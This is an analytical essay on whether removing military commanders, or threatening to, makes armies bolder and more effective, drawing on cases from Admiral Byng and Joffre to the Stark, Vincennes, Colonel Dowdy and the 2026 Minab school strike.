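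Captains relieved for health reasons are hard to classify. In December 1941, Lieutenant Commander Mumma of the *Sailfish* attacked two destroyers, which dropped almost two dozen depth charges on him. According to Blair, Mumma "went to pieces" and handed the boat to his executive officer. He lost his command, received the Navy Cross, and later led the Navy's torpedo boats in the Southwest Pacific. Blair treats his case as an early sign of a widespread reluctance to attack, even though Mumma had just attacked two destroyers. But a report of exhaustion could also hide fear, since a frightened captain and a kind superior might both prefer that explanation.

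The small number of removals also doesn't show that few captains were timid. Junge wants to dispel the idea that many were, but by his own figure, 76 patrols passed without an attack, so many cautious captains could have kept their commands. Holwitt thinks timid captains and unrealistic tactics held the submarines back as much as faulty torpedoes did, although he relies on Blair for this. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the sightings and attacks in each captain's patrol reports.

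The list of removals also cannot show whether the Navy punished caution more than recklessness. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war, and a captain whose gamble failed often went down with his boat, so his superiors never had to decide whether to relieve him.

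## Does the threat of removal make commanders bolder and armies more effective?

Removing bad commanders probably makes an army somewhat more effective. There is much less evidence that the threat of removal makes the remaining commanders bolder. Severe threats seem to make some of them more cautious, or stop them from using their judgment at all.

Removing a commander can put a better person in command (selection) or change the behavior of commanders who keep their posts (deterrence). It also causes disruption. If the army relieved Colonel Pettit, for example, her successor would not know for the first week or two which battalion commanders to trust. Only evidence of deterrence would show that wartime careers push officers toward boldness, because an army could improve a great deal through selection even if no officer ever acted differently out of fear.

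### Did divisions improve under new generals?

In *Leadership and Military Effectiveness* (2018), the political scientists Dan Reiter and William Wagstaff compared the performance of American and German divisions in North Africa, the Mediterranean and western Europe between 1941 and 1945 with the careers of their generals. According to the summary in Wagstaff's doctoral dissertation, *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (2017), generals whose divisions did badly lost their commands sooner, and a division's performance improved after its general was removed for cause. The first finding counts against the suspicion that friendship with Marshall or Eisenhower decided most removals, although friends may still have received more time.

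A division may improve after a removal because the new general is better, but luck could also produce the improvement. Suppose that ten equally good generals each have a three-in-ten chance of a bad month. On average three have one, and their superior removes all three. If the replacements are no better, each has a seven-in-ten chance of avoiding a bad month, so on average about two of the three divisions will seem to have improved. A division may also improve because fresh troops arrive at about the same time as the new general, or because it moves to an easier sector.

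The best comparison for divisions whose generals were removed is with divisions that did just as badly but kept theirs. This comparison is still imperfect, because superiors presumably keep the generals they consider blameless, and those divisions may have had different problems.

According to Wagstaff, the US Army judged battles in the Second World War largely by how much ground its units gained. By that measure, a general who never attacked looks much the same as one whose attack failed, so a statistical link between poor performance and removal does not show that superiors were punishing caution.

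Other research supports the idea that leaders matter, though perhaps not at the level of divisions. Dippel and Ferrara (2023), in *What makes Effective Leaders*, matched Union Army units in the Civil War to their officers and used changes of officer to separate the leader's effect from the unit's. Captains, who led companies of a hundred men, had the most influence on whether a unit held together. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, extended the work to weekly records and 2.2 million soldiers. A unit that holds together under fire does not necessarily win, but if captains matter this much, a new division commander may achieve most by replacing officers below him. Raymond McLain evidently thought so, since he wanted many officers removed when he took over the 90th Division.

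A new commander can also be worse than the old one. The British 51st Highland Division had done well in North Africa and Sicily under Douglas Wimberley. Charles Bullen-Smith replaced him in August 1943. Observers in Normandy the next summer thought the division had declined, and Bernard Montgomery relieved Bullen-Smith in late July 1944. The Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness* (2017) describes the change of general as the one obvious difference, but the division's veterans had also been fighting for a long time by that summer, and Normandy was a different kind of battlefield.

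Historians disagree about how much disruption harms an army. *Winning Teams*, a thesis at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, lists stable personnel among the main things that set apart successful American infantry divisions in the Second World War. CSBA's *US Army Unit Manning* (2004) finds the link between stability and effectiveness less clear than people often assert. Both studies are about whole units, and losing thousands of trained soldiers is surely worse than losing one general. Wagstaff argues that changing a commander is easy compared with developing a weapon or a new strategy, since superiors usually have a successor in mind. Bradley did in 1944, but this is much less true of an army in its first month of war.

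### Korea and Vietnam

Wagstaff's dissertation uses a similar method to study two later wars, with new data on the performance of American divisions and the careers of their commanders. For the Korean War, he also recorded each general's personal ties and compared Douglas MacArthur's time in command with the period after it. He concludes that MacArthur's patronage protected connected officers from the consequences of poor performance and that the army fought worse as a result. A superior who removed one of MacArthur's friends risked damaging his own career.

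The army found it harder to replace commanders in Korea than in 1942, even though it had better candidates. Of the 17 generals who commanded a corps in Korea, 13 had led a division in the Second World War, and most of the division commanders also had relevant combat experience.

The Vietnam results give less support to the case for removal. Wagstaff finds that senior leaders did identify and remove underperforming division commanders, but that this did little to improve combat performance. He also tested the effect separately for periods when a division was already doing badly, which is closer to the right comparison. The general may not have been the main problem, or the army's measure of success, by then relative casualties, may have been a poor way to identify good generals. Either way, an army cannot count on the improvement found in the Second World War whenever it removes a general.

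### How does a superior find out who failed?

Wagstaff also built a mathematical model of how a superior learns which officers are incompetent. In the model, a senior commander has one general below him, and that general has two subordinates. The general and his subordinates have fought together and know which of them are competent. The senior commander sees only whether the battle went well, and a bad general may have won through luck or greater numbers. But the senior commander can ask the two subordinates about the general.

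The subordinates want a competent general, but they also want promotion, and removing the general creates a vacancy. In the model, a subordinate who keeps his post under a competent general gets 2 points. If both subordinates denounce that general and the senior commander removes him, each gets 1 point for keeping his own post, plus the probability *p* that the next general is competent, plus half of ψ, the value of the promotion, because they share the chance of getting it. They are therefore honest about a competent general only if 1 + *p* + ψ/2 is no more than 2, which means *p* ≤ 1 − ψ/2.

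If the promotion is worth 0.6 points, subordinates tell the truth as long as no more than 70 percent of possible replacements are competent. If 50 percent are competent, denouncing a good general brings them 1.8 points, less than the 2 they already have. At 80 percent it brings 2.1, so they have a reason to lie. A better pool of officers therefore makes accusations less reliable, because an ambitious subordinate runs less risk of getting an incompetent replacement.

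For subordinates to be honest, removing an officer must also be moderately difficult. If it is very difficult, the senior commander will ignore complaints and the general may punish whoever made them, so subordinates keep quiet. If it is very easy, the senior commander may dismiss everyone after a defeat, so telling the truth protects nobody. Such mass dismissals are more likely in an army that expects to win easily, because its leaders will blame any defeat on the generals.

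Blame-shifting is a bigger problem when the senior commander asks officers at both levels about each other. After a defeat, two incompetent officers can protect one another by saying nothing, unless the commander is prepared to remove both for their silence. After a victory in which one of them did badly, each may blame the other, and the commander may learn nothing. Wagstaff writes that Eisenhower asked only the lower-ranking officers after Kasserine but both levels after Salerno.

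The submarine officers Slade Cutter and Dudley Morton faced the temptation in the model. Each took over from a captain he thought was failing. Both stood to gain, but their later success suggests they were right. An officer who accuses his captain of failing and then does no better himself is harder to believe.

The model is about selection. Its officers are either competent or incompetent, and they cannot become bolder in response to a colleague's removal.

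### When fear makes generals cautious

Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, model deterrence more directly. Their general receives a private sign of whether conditions favor an attack, then chooses whether to attack or hold his position. A competent general always reads the sign correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance. Nobody, including the general, knows for certain whether he is competent. The ruler learns something from the result of an attack but very little if the general holds his position, and then decides whether to replace him.

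Suppose the ruler thinks the general has a 70 percent chance of being competent and the likely replacement only a 50 percent chance. If the general does nothing, he keeps his post. If he attacks when the signs look good, there is a 15 percent chance that he has misread them, because there is a 30 percent chance that he is incompetent, and incompetent generals misread the signs half the time. He may well accept that risk if removal means a quiet retirement, but if it means prison or death, he has a strong reason to wait, even though attacking would be right for his country.

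Now suppose the general has lost some battles and the ruler thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that he is competent. If the general waits, the ruler will replace him. He therefore attacks even if the signs look bad, because there is still a 35 percent chance that conditions are good. Severe punishment thus makes respected generals too cautious and distrusted generals reckless. Kedziora and Stone expect generals to use their expertise properly only when they do not fear severe treatment after removal. They think this helps explain why democracies tend to win their wars, and they illustrate it by comparing Churchill's generals with Hitler's.

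The model leaves out a lot. For example, rulers can often learn about a general without a battle, as Lincoln did by counting the days McClellan took to march, and this makes waiting less safe for the general. But the model suggests that Marshall's army may have benefited because removal did not always end an officer's career.

George Patton, an aggressive commander himself, worried that even these removals would weaken other commanders by making them afraid. The Washington Times (2012) quotes his diary, in which he complained that Collins and Bradley were "too prone to cut off heads" and predicted that division commanders would lose confidence. Like Gavin, he thought a general should not be condemned for an initial failure with a new division. Patton may have misjudged how the others felt, but he knew most of them.

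### Admiral Byng and the Royal Navy

In May 1756 Vice Admiral John Byng tried to relieve the British garrison on Minorca, which a French army was besieging. His leading ships took heavy damage, while others, including his flagship, never got close enough to fight effectively. According to HistoryNet, he consulted his senior captains, decided that continuing would gain nothing, and sailed back to Gibraltar. The garrison surrendered about a month later. A court-martial cleared Byng of cowardice but convicted him of failing to do his utmost, which carried a mandatory death sentence. The court asked for mercy, but the king refused, and marines shot Byng in March 1757. Voltaire joked that the British killed an admiral from time to time "to encourage the others."

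An earlier punishment may have contributed to Byng's caution. Admiral Thomas Mathews had left the line of battle to attack a Franco-Spanish fleet off Toulon in 1744, and a court-martial on which Byng sat dismissed him from the navy. When Byng's flag captain urged him to bear down on the French at Minorca, Byng answered that he wanted to avoid Mathews's mistake of failing to keep his ships together. His answer is unusually direct evidence that punishing one commander can deter another, in this case from acting boldly.

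*To Encourage the Others* (2018), by George Yagi Jr., argues that Byng's execution had a profound effect and pushed other officers to fight. The usual evidence is the navy's aggressive conduct over the next few years, especially Edward Hawke's pursuit of a French fleet into a rocky bay during a storm in 1759. But Hawke had already distinguished himself at Toulon, 13 years before Byng died, by leaving the line to attack. Britain also had more ships than France by 1759, so the victories alone are not enough to show that fear was the cause.

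Voth and Xu present much better evidence in *Encouraging Others*. They found that officers related to Byng performed much better after his execution. They then looked at 963 courts-martial and found that captains related to a convicted officer also performed much better in battle afterwards. Officers who still had other powerful connections improved little.

Fear of a firing squad should have affected every officer, so this last finding suggests that the loss of protection mattered more. An officer whose influential relative had fallen now had to earn promotion by fighting. If so, this resembles Wagstaff's finding about MacArthur, that the threat of punishment means little to officers with a powerful friend. The comparison between related and unrelated officers is stronger evidence of a causal effect than any list of victories. But relatives may also have wanted to restore the family's name,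 or have received assignments with more chances to fight after the trial.

According to Wagstaff's summary, the economist Douglas Allen attributes the navy's success to a system of incentives that combined severe punishments, close monitoring, well-designed pay and tactics that committed ships to win or sink. Captains received a share of the value of the ships they captured, which rewarded them for finding enemies but could also tempt them to chase rich merchant ships instead of warships. Fighting in a line made it easier for an admiral to see who was holding back. British fleets also preferred to attack from upwind, where a captain could not easily drift out of the battle.

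In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2005) objects that Allen treats the navy's rules as an efficient solution to a monitoring problem. Farrell considers this a common flaw in how economists explain institutions. The objection is serious, because a rule can survive for a century out of habit or because it suits the people in charge. Allen's account also makes it hard to say how much punishment contributed, since captains faced all of these incentives at once.

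The navy did not try only its worst officers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929) notes that for a century, courts-martial followed nearly every important British naval battle. After a defeat the navy tried an admiral, and after a victory it made some of the captains explain themselves, often for trivial faults. Horatio Nelson broke with this tradition and relied less on trials, yet his captains were among the most aggressive the navy ever had, although they had grown up in a service that remembered Byng.

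### Joffre's removals in 1914

Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, removed generals faster than Marshall did. France's opening offensives of August 1914 failed with heavy losses. By the time the battle of the Marne began on 6 September, Joffre had replaced two army commanders, about ten corps commanders and more than thirty division commanders. He sent some of them to Limoges, far from the front, and *limoger* became the French word for dismissing someone from a post.

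Joffre's reasons varied. Some generals were old or exhausted, others had lost control of their troops, and many had failed in attacks that Joffre himself had ordered. The best-known case is Charles Lanrezac of the Fifth Army. In late August he retreated from Charleroi in Belgium without waiting for permission, and probably saved his army from encirclement. He then argued with Joffre about a counterattack at Guise, which he carried out with some success on the 29th. Joffre no longer trusted him to advance, and replaced him on 3 September with Louis Franchet d'Espèrey, who readily agreed to attack at the Marne.

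The choice of replacements explains much of what followed. Ferdinand Foch rose from commanding a corps to commanding an army within weeks. Philippe Pétain, a colonel close to retirement when the war began, commanded a corps by the autumn. But Pétain became one of the most careful French commanders and strongly preferred artillery to hasty infantry attacks, so Joffre's removals did not simply replace cautious generals with bold ones.

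Evidence that the threat of removal made commanders bolder is much harder to find. The French armies attacked at the Marne because Joffre ordered them all to attack and the Germans had left an opening, so the attack doesn't show whether the generals who had survived the purge would have hesitated without the threat of dismissal. The French offensives of 1915 gained little ground and caused enormous casualties. Fear of dismissal may have kept some generals from telling Joffre that an attack was hopeless, but he wanted those offensives and would probably have ordered most of them over their objections.

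### Pavlov and the fear of retreat

Dmitry Pavlov commanded the Soviet forces in Belorussia when Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. Within a week the Germans had surrounded much of his army group and taken Minsk. Stalin removed him at the end of June. After a short trial, a court convicted him of cowardice, inaction and letting his troops lose control of the battle, and by late July he had been executed, along with several of his senior officers. The Soviet authorities cleared his name in 1957.

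Pavlov was unready, but Stalin had forbidden his commanders to take steps that might provoke the Germans. Pavlov did try to attack after the invasion, launching a counterattack near Grodno on Moscow's orders, but it failed. His execution also did little to bring in better commanders, because the generals who took over his army group suffered huge defeats of their own that summer and autumn.

Its effect on other commanders was probably harmful. In September the Germans were closing a ring around the Soviet armies near Kiev. Ivan Bagramyan, a staff officer, brought the local commander, Mikhail Kirponos, spoken permission to withdraw. In Bagramyan's later account, Kirponos refused to move without a written order and asked Moscow to confirm. The answer took more than a day, and by then the Germans had closed the ring. The Soviet Union lost over 600,000 soldiers, and Kirponos died trying to break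 out.

Historians often connect his refusal with Pavlov's fate. That seems a reasonable guess, but Kirponos had other warnings. Stalin had just replaced Kirponos's immediate superior, Semyon Budyonny, for recommending a withdrawal, and an August order had threatened to execute commanders who surrendered and arrest their families. An earlier retreat would not have saved everyone, since the Germans moved faster than the Soviet infantry. Still, Kirponos could see what was happening and had permission to act. The threat of punishment was meant to make commanders fight harder, but it delayed his decision because he waited for a document that would protect him.

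### Rivalry among fighter pilots

Some of the best statistical evidence on incentives and risk in war concerns praise. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,081 German fighter pilots of the Second World War and followed them for 16 months on average. Superiors could not control a pilot once a fight had begun, so each pilot decided for himself whether to press an attack or break off.

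The German armed forces occasionally praised a pilot by name in their daily radio bulletin. Only 60 fighter pilots were ever named. The study measures how other pilots reacted when the bulletin named someone who had once served in their squadron. In June 1944, for example, it named Franz Doerr for shooting down 12 aircraft in a day. Walter Schuck had flown with Doerr but had left the squadron 20 months earlier, so the two no longer faced the same weather or enemies. Their separation makes it easier to distinguish rivalry from other reasons two pilots might do well in the same month.

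In an ordinary month, pilots who at some point had a former comrade honored shot down 0.7 aircraft on average, and 2.7 percent of them died. In the month of the honor, they shot down 1.4 on average, and more than 4.1 percent died. The researchers inferred some of these deaths from a pilot's disappearance from the records, which could also mean capture or a severe wound. As a check, they looked at former comrades of pilots whose records were similar to those of the honored pilots but whom the bulletin had not named, and found no such reaction.

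The effect depended on skill. In an earlier version of the study, Ager, Bursztyn and Voth report that the best pilots shot down more aircraft and died no more often, while average pilots shot down only a few more and died at a significantly higher rate. An air force that encourages such rivalry may lose many ordinary pilots for little benefit. Stark writes that the American air force, unlike the German one, tried to limit the stress on its pilots.

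This is strong evidence that fear of falling behind a colleague can make people take greater risks, even when nobody threatens their jobs. Commanders differ because they mostly risk other people's lives and have staffs who can argue with them, but they are also competitive. When Hermann Göring summoned the ace Werner Mölders to Berlin for three days during the Battle of Britain, Mölders agreed to go only if Göring grounded his rival Adolf Galland for the same three days, and Göring did.

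The study may understate the harm from rivalry because it includes only pilots who claimed at least one victory, and most German fighter pilots never did. A beginner who heard a friend's name on the radio, took a foolish risk and died before shooting anything down does not appear in the data.

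## Since 1945, has hesitation or haste cost commanders more?

American commanders since 1945 have seldom lost their posts for either hesitation or haste. In the most famous removal of the period, Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in Korea. The clearest case of removal for slowness is a Marine colonel who lost his command in Iraq in 2003. Commanders whose forces struck the wrong target have sometimes lost their posts and sometimes kept them without a reprimand. Superiors have been harsher on commanders caught unprepared by an enemy attack.

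Two US Navy cases in the Persian Gulf, about a year apart, seem to show that hesitation hurts commanders' careers more than haste. A captain who failed to shoot lost his command, while another who shot down an airliner remained in command of his ship.

### The *Stark*

In 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the frigate USS *Stark* was on patrol. On the evening of 17 May, an American radar plane reported an Iraqi jet flying south, about an hour before the jet fired on the *Stark*. The report caused little alarm because Iraq was not hostile to the United States and its pilots often flew this way.

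The *Stark*'s own radar picked up the jet about eleven minutes before the attack. Captain Glenn Brindel knew about it but soon left the bridge. About five minutes before the first missile struck, a sailor asked whether to warn the jet by radio, and the officer running the watch decided to wait. Nobody noticed at first when the jet then turned toward the ship. It fired two Exocet missiles, the first from about 22 nautical miles away. An Exocet covers roughly ten nautical miles a minute, so the crew had a little over two minutes before the first one hit. They used part of that time to radio the pilot to ask who he was. The first missile did not explode but spread burning fuel, and the second exploded about half a minute later. Thirty-seven sailors died.

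The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at an incoming missile without a human decision if the crew sets it to automatic. The crew had left it on standby. Even on automatic it might not have saved the ship, because the superstructure blocked its aim at the missiles and Brindel would have had to turn the ship before it could fire at them. The crew also armed the launchers too late to fire chaff, metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar.

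The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the *Stark* had the means and the authority to defend itself, and it blamed Brindel for not preparing his crew. The Navy relieved him in June. Sharp recommended a court-martial, but the commander of the Atlantic Fleet reprimanded Brindel instead. Brindel retired early, at the lower rank of commander.

The captain was removed for unreadiness, much as Short was in 1941. Hesitation contributed in the last five minutes, when the watch officer put off the radio warning, but the larger failure was that almost none of the ship's weapons were ready to fire. Afterwards the Navy revised its rules for the Gulf to stress that a captain need not wait for the other side to shoot first.

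### The *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had followed Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters and was fighting them. At 10:17 Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Missiles from the *Vincennes*, commanded by Captain William Rogers, hit the plane less than eight minutes later and killed all 290 people aboard.

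Within about three minutes of the Airbus's takeoff, Rogers's crew had labeled it an Iranian F-14 fighter and begun sending radio warnings. Seven of the ten warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the three on the civilian frequency did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, then waited until the plane was about half that distance away. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the missiles struck 38 seconds later.

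The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a system that linked the ship's radar, computers and missiles, but a person still decided when to fire. The Aegis recordings show the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but several of the crew reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One later explanation is that Aegis had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old number to a military aircraft far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane that was descending.

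Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry attributed the misreadings mostly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. It recommended no punishment for him, and the Pentagon rejected even a letter of censure for the officer coordinating air defense. Rogers finished his normal tour in 1989 and received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. He then ran a tactical training school and retired in 1991 without becoming an admiral, as most captains do.

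Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, was watching the same aircraft and judged before the missiles struck that it was no threat, although, unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle at the time. In 1989 he published an article criticizing the *Vincennes* as habitually too aggressive.

### Why two captains cannot prove a rule

The two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether commanders are punished more for hesitation or haste. The *Stark*'s dead were American sailors, while those on Flight 655 were civilians, most of them from a country the US Navy was fighting. Brindel's failures began with how he had trained and organized his watch, while Rogers based his decision on a few minutes of false reports. The US government also had a diplomatic reason to protect Rogers, since punishing him would have looked like admitting guilt. In 1996 the United States agreed to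 pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

The cases are not independent either. Rogers commanded in waters where an air attack on the *Stark* had killed 37 Americans the year before, under rules the Navy had revised because of it. If that attack made captains readier to shoot, part of the apparent preference for haste was a reaction to one disaster.

The comparison also leaves out the captains who were right to wait or to fire. Captains in the Gulf let unidentified aircraft pass many times, and hardly anyone recorded those decisions.

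The US military has punished some later strikes on the wrong target but not others. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel, including a general, and suspended one officer from command. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the military punished nobody. Commanders have also been removed for being unprepared. In September 2012 Taliban fighters got into Camp Bastion in Afghanistan, killed two Marines and destroyed six jets. A year later, the head of the Marine Corps made two Marine generals retire because they had not protected the base properly.

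### Joe Dowdy on the road to Baghdad

Colonel Joe Dowdy's removal in April 2003 is much closer to the theory. He commanded the 1st Marine Regiment, about 6,000 men, during the invasion of Iraq. His superior, James Mattis, commanded the 1st Marine Division and wanted to reach Baghdad as fast as possible.

The regiment first fell behind at Nasiriyah, where it stopped for 24 hours because resistance was heavier than expected. Dowdy considered a 150-mile detour but was not sure he had enough fuel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blog post *WSJ on the case of Colonel Dowdy*.

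The next dispute was over the city of Kut. Task & Purpose's *As Kelly Eyes The Door, A Look Back At Him And Mattis*, an excerpt from Ricks's *The Generals*, gives Dowdy's version, from an interview with a Marine historian. He was originally ordered to go around Kut. John Kelly, Mattis's assistant, asked over the radio why he didn't drive straight through it. Dowdy had reports of minefields on that route and thought the commander on the spot should decide. Kelly called again in the middle of the night, said he was tired of the regiment "sitting on its ass", and threatened to recommend Dowdy's removal.

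Kelly may not have been entirely fair. A press report reproduced by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, quotes a Marine officer who said that the regiment's task at Kut included a feint to draw fire from Iraqi guns so that aircraft could find them. The Iraqis did not respond, so the regiment could easily have looked idle to a headquarters some distance away.

Dowdy went around the city and drove through the night to the bridges beyond it. Cooper (2004), in *How a Marine Lost His Command In Race to Baghdad*, describes an 18-hour race that Dowdy considered the best maneuver of his life. On 4 April he flew to Mattis's headquarters, where Mattis removed him and, by Dowdy's account, asked him for the ammunition from his pistol.

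AFP's *US Marine commander relieved of post in Iraq* (2003) reported on the day Dowdy was removed that the military had given no reason. A division spokesman later called the removal "a decision based on operating tempo". The Los Angeles Times' *Marine Commander Relieved of Duties* reported that superiors had accused him of being too cautious, and noted that the Army's 3rd Infantry Division had reached the edge of Baghdad by a different road, well ahead of the Marines. Dowdy's superiors were therefore comparing him with faster colleagues as well as with the plan.

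Dowdy thought Mattis was going to remove him for exhaustion. He had not slept for two days, and when Mattis asked why he wasn't pressing harder in the cities, he answered that he loved his Marines and did not want to waste their lives. He then rambled about his low self-esteem as a young man. According to We Are The Mighty, Mattis's staff described him as abnormally tired and so worried about his men's welfare that he was not using the regiment's full strength. One man in the regiment had been killed in two weeks of fighting. Dowdy's supporters could call that good leadership, but Mattis considered it a lack of aggression.

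Slowness was probably the main reason Mattis removed Dowdy. Kelly had been complaining about it for days, before anyone knew how the drive on Baghdad would end, and Mattis chose a successor, John Toolan, who was known for aggression and sped up the advance at once. Exhaustion may have been the deciding factor in the tent, because Mattis went outside to think before he made up his mind. Dowdy's main complaint is also reasonable, since he had just done what his superiors wanted.

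The case also gives some evidence of deterrence. Dowdy moved faster after hearing the threat, although he also had direct orders to hurry. He left the Marines the next year and eventually worked for NASA. But Task & Purpose calls him the only senior officer removed during the invasion, so other colonels could reasonably have seen his removal as an exception.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The death toll remains uncertain. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media first counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182, according to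 *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). By November, Iran's count was 168 dead in total, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Earlier reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Every count puts the number of children killed above one hundred.

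The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security describes how, between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. By 2026 it was clearly recognizable as a school in satellite images. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set the target coordinates from that listing. The New York Times (2026) reported these preliminary findings on 11 March.

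In July three anonymous sources gave CNN a more damaging account. They said the Pentagon's targeting software had displayed warnings that the data was old and needed checking again, and senior officials bypassed the checks for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, haste directly caused this error of action.

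Nobody has shown that AI chose the school. The US military was using AI tools to speed up its targeting during the war, but Central Command declined to say whether they had a role in this strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A drone specialist interviewed by Air Force Times also blamed stale data, as well as cuts to the staff who verified it. He works on making drones more autonomous, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with what the officials said. The AI tools could still have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than people could recheck old records.

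The investigation has been slow. A general from outside Central Command took it over and submitted a first version in April, but Central Command then held on to it, according to lawmakers quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the work was "coming to an end", but lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation who said that the military had known within hours that it was responsible. The Iranian state owns Press TV, but AP (2026) had similarly reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately. Iran has since sued in the United States and four European countries, and a court in Tehran held its first civil hearing on the strike in November.

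Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had announced no discipline against anyone. After the Kunduz attack, it published its findings and the punishments in under seven months. The officers involved in Minab may still face consequences, but other commanders have so far seen no public sign that officers lose their posts for hastily striking the wrong target.

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

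Pete Hegseth, who has denounced risk aversion in the armed forces, has removed senior officers at a rate with no recent parallel. Miller (2026), in *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner*, reported that nearly two dozen military leaders had been fired or forced to retire by the end of October. Counts vary because some include civilians or officers whom Hegseth only passed over. The reasons for removal below come mostly from Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026).

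| Officer | Post | Departure | Official or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQ Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Fired February 2025 | Hegseth had criticized him for promoting diversity policies |
| Lisa Franchetti | Chief of naval operations | Fired February 2025 | Hegseth had reportedly called her a "DEI hire" |
| Timothy Haugh | National Security Agency and Cyber Command | Fired April 2025 | None given; an activist had urged Trump to fire him |
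| Jeffrey Kruse | Defense Intelligence Agency | Fired August 2025 | None given; his agency's assessment of strikes on Iran had angered Trump |
| Alvin Holsey | Southern Command | Announced retirement October 2025 | None given |
| Randy George | Army chief of staff | Forced out April 2026 | Reportedly a dispute over promotions |
| Christopher Donahue | Army forces in Europe and Africa | Announced exit July 2026 | Hegseth reportedly opposed extending his career |
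| Brett Sylvia | Senior planner, Joint Staff | Fired October 2026 | Accusation of leaking classified information |

None of these officers officially lost a post for caution in battle, and most did not command forces in combat. George was in the job during the first weeks of the Iran war. Time (2026) reports that one official complained to Axios about Hegseth firing a general who was busy getting equipment and people to the front. The Daily Beast, citing The New York Times, reports that George had refused to take two Black and two female officers off a promotion list.

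Holsey comes closest to a removal for caution. His command ran the American attacks on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Press reports at the time said that Hegseth thought Holsey was not moving quickly or aggressively enough against traffickers, and that Holsey had doubts about whether the attacks were legal. Going slowly because an order may be unlawful is a different problem from McClellan's caution, though the two might look alike to a commander's superiors.

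Hegseth has explained so few of these decisions that caution could have played a part in others. But without explanations, officers also learn less from them. Star Tribune's *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* describes anxiety and mistrust among senior officers, who cannot predict what he will do next. They reasonably fear displeasing him, but have no particular reason to think that attacking sooner would protect them.

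### Israel, Ukraine and Russia

The best recent Israeli case of removal for slowness is from the 2006 Lebanon war. In August, after two weeks of criticism that the ground campaign was making no progress, the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, sent his deputy to oversee Udi Adam, the general in charge of the front. Adam resigned the next month. He said that his superiors had held him back, and the government had in fact hesitated for weeks over a large invasion.

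The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 ended the careers of senior Israeli officers because the military was unprepared. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, resigned in April 2024, and Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, left in March 2025. Both took responsibility for the failure. Israel also punished officers for a mistaken attack. On 1 April 2024 its drones killed seven workers for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, and by 5 April the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. Several of the dead were citizens of friendly countries, which probably sped up the decision, since Israeli strikes that killed many more Palestinians seldom led to similar punishment.

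Of three generals Ukraine removed in 2024, only Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief, might count as too slow, and the evidence for that is weak. Volodymyr Zelensky replaced him in February after a failed counteroffensive and a long disagreement over mobilization, and Zaluzhnyi's popularity may also have mattered. Yurii Halushkin lost the command at Kharkiv in May, when Russian troops crossed the border there, and investigators arrested him the following January for allegedly failing to prepare the defenses. Zelensky removed Yurii Sodol in June, a day after an officer publicly accused him of causing enormous Ukrainian losses.

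Russian cases are harder to judge because Moscow rarely confirms a removal. British intelligence reported in May 2022 that Russia had suspended Serhiy Kisel, who commanded a tank army, for failing to take Kharkiv. Alexander Lapin lost his command after the retreat from Lyman that autumn, and Rustam Muradov reportedly lost his after failed attacks on Vuhledar with heavy losses. Both later received other senior posts. Ivan Popov, who led an army in southern Ukraine, said he lost his command in July 2023 for complaining about his troops' losses and lack of support.

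In late 2024 Russian military bloggers reported that Gennady Anashkin had lost command of the southern group of forces because officers under him had invented advances near Siversk. If the bloggers were right, the pressure to show progress had produced false reports as well as attacks. The British assessment of May 2022 had predicted that such removals would also lead Russian officers to pass important decisions up to their superiors to try to avoid blame.

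## Do militaries now reward speed and the use of AI?

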